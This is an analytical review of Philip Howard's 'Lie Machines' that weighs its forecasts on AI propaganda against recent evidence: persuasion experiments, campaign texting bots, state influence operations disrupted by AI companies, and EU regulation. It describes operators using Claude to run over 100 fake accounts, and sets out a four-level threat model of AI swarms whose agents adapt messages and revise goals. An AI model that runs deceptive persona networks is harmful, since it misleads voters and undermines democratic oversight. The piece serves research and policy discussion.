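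Chatbots seem to persuade through the number of claims they make, not through the false ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both December 2025 papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But a model under pressure to produce more claims gets more of them wrong, and listeners don't filter out the errors. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

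This creates a difficulty for Howard's definition of a lie machine, in which political actors produce the lies. A campaign could now sincerely instruct a model to argue from the evidence and still send out thousands of false statements. The errors may also be more common on one political side. Vargiu and Nai report that the models in Lin and colleagues' experiments made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stay factual.

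### Campaigns that text back

American campaigns have started to hold such conversations with voters. Several companies sell chatbots that answer text messages on a candidate's behalf, according to a July NPR report, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). A person nearly always writes the opening message, and the bot takes over when somebody replies. One company, Convos, worked for ten campaigns in 2025. By July 2026 it had about half of the 100 or more campaigns it wanted for the midterm election year. Another, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in 2026.

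These figures come from sellers, and the total number of campaigns using the technique is unknown, partly because clients prefer not to talk about it. Experts told Javaid that Republicans had adopted AI faster than Democrats, but one of the largest known uses was Democratic. Deseret News (2026) reports that Defend Our Courts, a Democrat-aligned political action committee, hired Convos to text more than a million voters during a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks.

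Both companies' numbers work out to roughly one conversation per hundred texts or voters, which severely limits what the bots can do. If each Wisconsin conversation had the effect that Lin and colleagues measured in the presidential race, and one point on their scale is worth one vote in a hundred, the bot would have gained its side about 300 votes from a million people. The assumption is crude, and the true number could be lower because experimenters pay participants to keep talking. Three hundred votes could matter in a very close race, but far more people would have to reply for the bots to become a powerful campaign tool.

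The bots do resemble Howard's mechanism in one respect, because they record what each voter asks about and the campaigns use this to shape later messages. But the voters supply the data themselves in the conversation, and the bot speaks for the candidate, often in the candidate's voice, without pretending to be anyone the voter knows. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports from 2026 or earlier that covert influence operations also hold two-way text conversations, which is closer to what Howard feared.

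Campaigns have used AI against opponents more openly. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo ran AI-made adverts featuring Zohran Mamdani and drew wide criticism for them, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. More than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, but evidence is growing that such adverts can backfire.

### Governments as customers

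AI companies provide much of the evidence about foreign governments' use of AI, because they can see what users ask for. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which OpenAI took as signs of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

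In June OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, which it described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Some of the operators invented personas of Chinese immigrants and other residents of the United States to encourage an influencer who criticised the country, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). In August the company banned accounts from Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

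Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the company disrupted operations by state propaganda institutions, among other users. The news outlet WDBO counts nine influence cases in the report, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people and promoted the same political view over a week.

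The influence-for-hire trade that Howard observed in Poland and Brazil has changed too. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes an operation that used Claude to build and coordinate more than 100 social media accounts for its clients. These accounts reached tens of thousands of real accounts in many countries and languages. At the Polish consultant's figure of fifteen identities per employee, running 100 accounts would once have taken about seven people.

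Each of these disclosures covers only the company's own service, so it leaves out operators who run open models on private hardware. The disclosures are good evidence that states and contractors use AI, but poor evidence of how much they use it or whether it changes anyone's mind.

### No confirmed swarms yet

The fullest version of Howard's forecast would be an AI swarm, a coordinated group of AI agents that keep up personas and adapt their messages. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) called such swarms an emerging and disruptive threat. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

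Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of AI use in campaigns. At the first, people use AI to write, translate or vary their messages. At the second, people direct a set of synthetic personas with distinct identities. At the third, agents watch how users respond and change their messages or targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which the researchers regard as speculative, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Most of the cases above belong on the first two levels. The Claude operation of 2025 came closest to the third, because the model coordinated accounts as well as writing for them.

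Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI models to come before autonomous swarms. People supply accounts, local knowledge and an established reputation, while models supply volume and translation. The Tinder bot of 2017 already divided the work this way. Language is another obstacle, at least in Africa, where models write less reliably in many local languages. But software for detecting manipulation has the same weakness, so speakers of those languages are not necessarily better protected.

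A good swarm would look like a real community, so investigators could miss one. But they keep finding much smaller operations, often clumsily run by people, and it would be odd if large autonomous ones were common and had all escaped notice.

### Verdicts

The available evidence doesn't settle whether Howard's forecast about household devices has come true. The persuasion experiments used survey answers, the texting companies learn from voters' replies, and the AI companies report what operators typed into a chatbot. A campaign could be buying data from televisions or watches without it appearing in any of these sources.

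Howard correctly predicted that political parties and governments would use AI, but these were his safest predictions, because both had adopted every earlier medium. His forecast of fake users who converse like people was bolder in 2020, and the technology to create them now exists.

| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fake users who converse like friends and family | Partly borne out | Models can persuade at a human pace, and operators run fake "ordinary people", but the documented personas do not pose as someone the target knows |
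| Such personas in private messages | Partly borne out | Chatbots text voters, but mostly on behalf of a candidate |
| Parties using AI on each other and on voters | Borne out | AI-made attack adverts and texting bots, with uncertain effects |
| Foreign governments using AI in influence operations | Borne out | OpenAI and Anthropic have disrupted state-linked users |
| Propaganda built from household device data | Open | The evidence above could not reveal it |

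## What remedies did the book propose, and what has been tried since?

Howard sees junk news as a symptom of a handful of technology firms holding most of the useful information about public life and using it for profit. According to Towhid's review, Howard describes a long shift in who holds the fullest information about society, from the church to the state and its libraries, and now to a few companies. Howard (2017) had already raised this idea in *Facebook and Twitter’s real sin goes beyond spreading fake news*, complaining that the companies had kept detailed information about voters' intentions to themselves while American and British pollsters, journalists and politicians made bad projections.

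This is why Howard wants more social media. People who quit a platform leave its owners in control of the data, and everyone else loses a record of what citizens think and need. He would rather keep the platforms and change their design. In *Exorcizing the ghost in the machine*, an interview with the data company Calligo, he suggests that platforms use machine learning to highlight emerging consensus instead of heated conflict. He had little faith in the platforms' own efforts, and called their recent policy changes "a drop in the bucket" in the 2020 podcast *Big Bad Data*.

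The diagnosis fits some of Howard's cases better than others. Control of personal data matters a great deal to microtargeting, but the IRA spread most of its material through unpaid posts under false names, which it could have done just as easily on a platform that shared its data with every library. Wider access to the data would mainly have helped outsiders catch the agency sooner. Howard's team could analyse the operation only because a Senate committee had obtained the data.

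### The five reforms

The last chapter of the book, "Future-proof solutions for a data-rich democracy", takes up 34 of its 170 pages. Towhid reports five proposals:

- Rules on how and when firms can profit from information about people.
- Clear explanations of the algorithms that choose news and adverts, confirmed by regular public audits.
- Easy access on social media to professionally produced news.
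- A supply of socially valuable data to libraries, public agencies and civil society groups.
- Shared repositories where outsiders can analyse the data.

Much of this wording comes almost unchanged from an essay Howard wrote for Foreign Policy magazine two years earlier, so the essay is a good guide to the details. Howard (2018), in *Phil Howard on democratizing data*, prefers regulating the trade in data to having governments regulate content. Regulating content would require somebody to review everything people post, and he thinks this would create "massive new censorship mechanisms".

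On profit, Howard would make firms tell any user who asks which advertisers, data miners and consultants have used information about them. This would include the final buyer, so if a data-mining firm combined a user's records and sold them to a political party, the user could find out which party. Many American states already bar data-mining firms from profiting from the sale of voter registration records, and he would extend that rule to other kinds of data, such as where people work.

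Howard proposes that public agencies audit algorithms. He points out that they already audit gambling machines and financial trading software without violating intellectual property rights. He would also require platforms to archive every advert, not only political ones.

To supply the data, Howard proposes a tithe under which 10% of all user data would go, "in a secured way", to health researchers, civic groups, journalists, educators and public science agencies, and platforms would reserve 10% of their adverts for public service announcements. The essay has no proposal on professional news, so the book seems to have added one. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Social media need a radical rebuild* (2020), his August 2020 Guardian article repeats the call for firms to contribute to public archives such as libraries. In the Calligo interview, he also proposes election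 guidelines that would give citizens more opportunities for civic expression.

Dwonch finds these ideas familiar and objects that the book does not engage with the policies of countries such as Germany, Brazil and India. A 2017 German law, for example, gave large platforms 24 hours to remove plainly illegal posts after a complaint. Howard had rejected this kind of content regulation, which may be why he left the law out, but readers weighing his alternative would want to know how the existing approach had worked.

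Towhid doubts that every democracy has institutions able to carry out the reforms. Howard argues in his essay that most democracies already have the libraries, science agencies and privacy regulators they need. But in their inventory, he and Bradshaw found government agencies manipulating social media in many countries, which gives Towhid's doubt some support. A public agency that receives a tenth of all user data is not a safeguard if the government is running a troll army. The Diplomatic Courier reviewer finds the remedies less detailed than the diagnosis, and adds that regulation is difficult because politicians are among those who benefit from lies.

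### Giving data away

Howard wants citizens to direct their own data by donating it. In a line from the book quoted by getAbstract, he calls for "new flows of data between our devices and the public institutions" and civic organisations that people want to support. A user would choose a charity, a medical research group or a political party, and the platform would have to send it the user's data. Europe already has part of the legal basis, since the General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain a copy of their data and pass it on. Some researchers already study data that volunteers have donated in this way.

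Flores-Saviaga, reviewing *Lie Machines*, asks how ordinary people would manage this. She is unsure whether Howard expects everyone to learn what their data is worth and how to handle it, which is hard to imagine in countries where many people have only a basic understanding of the internet. Howard himself told Calligo that people who manage their cookies know more about technology than average. If the same people donated their data, researchers would learn a lot about confident internet users and little about anyone else. The tithe avoids this bias because it takes data about everybody, but then citizens don't direct where their data goes.

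Another objection, one of principle, is that behavioural data that helps a health researcher or a civic group could also help a propagandist. The best-known data scandal of the period began with an academic, Aleksandr Kogan of Cambridge University. About 270,000 people installed his personality quiz, which also collected information about their Facebook friends, and he passed the results to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. Concern about privacy has also hindered honest research. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on social media and democracy, reports that legal barriers and ethical worries have discouraged academic work.

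Howard's essay contains partial answers. The tithe would go only to certain kinds of recipient, the non-profit rule would remove some of the incentive to trade data, and users could trace who had benefited. These measures would restrain commercial data brokers more than governments or parties, which want votes rather than profit. Howard includes political parties among the organisations to which people could donate, although by his own definition they are among the main producers of lies. The scheme would lose very little by leaving them off the list. It would also make sense to give researchers aggregated figures wherever these are enough, since a count of how many different people saw an advert can't be used to target any of them.

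### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to Howard's programme. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, a tenth of the population. The EU has designated about 25 such services, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a lecture by the researcher Katrin Weller. Each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections, and reduce them. An outside auditor then checks the company's compliance, and the company publishes the results.

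Howard wanted public agencies to do the audits, but under the DSA the companies hire the auditors. He also wanted users to get clear explanations. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the DSA risk reports as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, so the news site Tech Policy Press built an AI tool to search them.

A case against Meta shows that a company's own risk assessments can achieve little. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the strictest rules, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. Millions of these adverts had been shown billions of times in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged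 through Meta's first four annual assessments, and Meta had not introduced measures to detect fake accounts that posted such adverts in bulk, often automatically. Meta can still contest the finding. The adverts were commercial fraud, but an account that can post thousands of fake investment offers unnoticed could presumably post political lies too.

Regulators eventually acted on this, which is an argument for the system, but it took them more than two and a half years after the Commission opened the investigation in April 2024.

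Howard also wrote in 2018 that audits would put AI designers on notice that their own algorithms would one day face scrutiny. That scrutiny has started. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of designated services in August 2026, classing it as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI platforms.

### Access for researchers

The DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains that qualified researchers can claim data already visible on the platform, such as the number of likes, comments or reposts. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply for data that is not public. This is narrower and safer than Howard's tithe, because a researcher has to ask for particular data and show that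 it bears on a systemic risk.

Access to non-public data could let researchers answer questions that Howard could not. His Brexit estimate went wrong first on the number of people who had seen Vote Leave's adverts, which Facebook could have counted.

The companies have resisted even the easier kind of access. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). It found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its archive of adverts was unreliable and not transparent enough, and that the company had obstructed researchers. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes the researchers' route to the data as "fraught with obstacles". In July 2026 the Commission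 accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

X's deadline therefore falls in January 2027, just over three years after the Commission opened the case, and several national elections can take place in that time.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of DSA rules on researcher access, and it could fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, as SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* reports. Meta has since made binding commitments, but these cover reporting illegal posts and appealing moderation decisions, not researcher access, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify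 reporting illegal content*. The DSA case closest to Howard's subject is an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks, which was still open in early 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission opened it in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election.

Other matters have taken priority in DSA enforcement. Sarah K's (2026) review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. These are good reasons to regulate platforms, but progress on them is little evidence of whether the DSA can stop a lie machine.

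### Political adverts disappear

The EU has a separate regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025. Each advert must carry a label showing who paid for it, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted it. Targeting requires the person's explicit consent, and advertisers may not use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, to profile people. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political adverts in the three months before a vote. The regulation is close to Howard's demand that people be able to see who has used their data.

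The largest platforms responded by leaving the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both said the requirements were too broad or unworkable. Meta had responded similarly to a new Canadian law in 2023, blocking news on Facebook and Instagram rather than paying publishers. This was the reverse of Howard's proposal for easy access to professional journalism.

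A ban on political adverts prevents groups that admit to being political from repeating Vote Leave's campaign on those platforms. It does much less against an operation like the IRA's, which relied mainly on unpaid posts. It may also miss undeclared campaigns like the voter suppression adverts of 2016, because a group that hides its purpose from regulators will probably hide it from Google and Meta too. The ban also deprives honest candidates of a cheap way to reach voters, and researchers of a record of what campaigns paid to say.

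### The United States goes the other way

American researchers have no comparable right to data. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) examined Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok before the November midterms, the first American elections with AI built into every major platform. The companies had disclosed little about how their AI features work, how they test them or how far AI has replaced human reviewers. They had also cut back professional fact-checking and safety teams in favour of automated systems and notes written by users. These replacements can cover far more posts, but nobody had tested them as the main safeguard in a fast-moving election.

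Older sources of data have also closed. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers outside the EU therefore have less access to data than when Howard wrote the book.

The federal government has also withdrawn from much of this work. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and in April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. Supporters argued that such offices had encouraged the censorship of Americans.

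Howard expected to avoid the charge of censorship by regulating data instead of speech, but that distinction has not protected the EU. Fabbri (2026) recounts in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission did not publish its decision against X, and that the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026. The committee presented it as a "secret censorship ruling", according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The decision was about transparency, and none of the three breaches was a failure to remove posts, but the Commission made the accusation easier by not publishing the decision.

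### An international panel

In 2023 Howard helped launch the International Panel on the Information Environment, an independent scientific body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to Calligo, it brings together data scientists, engineers, neuroscientists and sociologists to assess the scale of misinformation, study its effects and propose solutions. One of its scientific panels has recommended a common international framework for auditing AI systems, which extends to AI the audits Howard proposed for social media in 2018.

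An international body could help countries that lack regulators, which partly answers Towhid's objection. But the panel cannot force companies to hand over data. It mainly reviews published research, so it depends on the access that platforms give other researchers. Governments would have to enforce any auditing framework it recommends.
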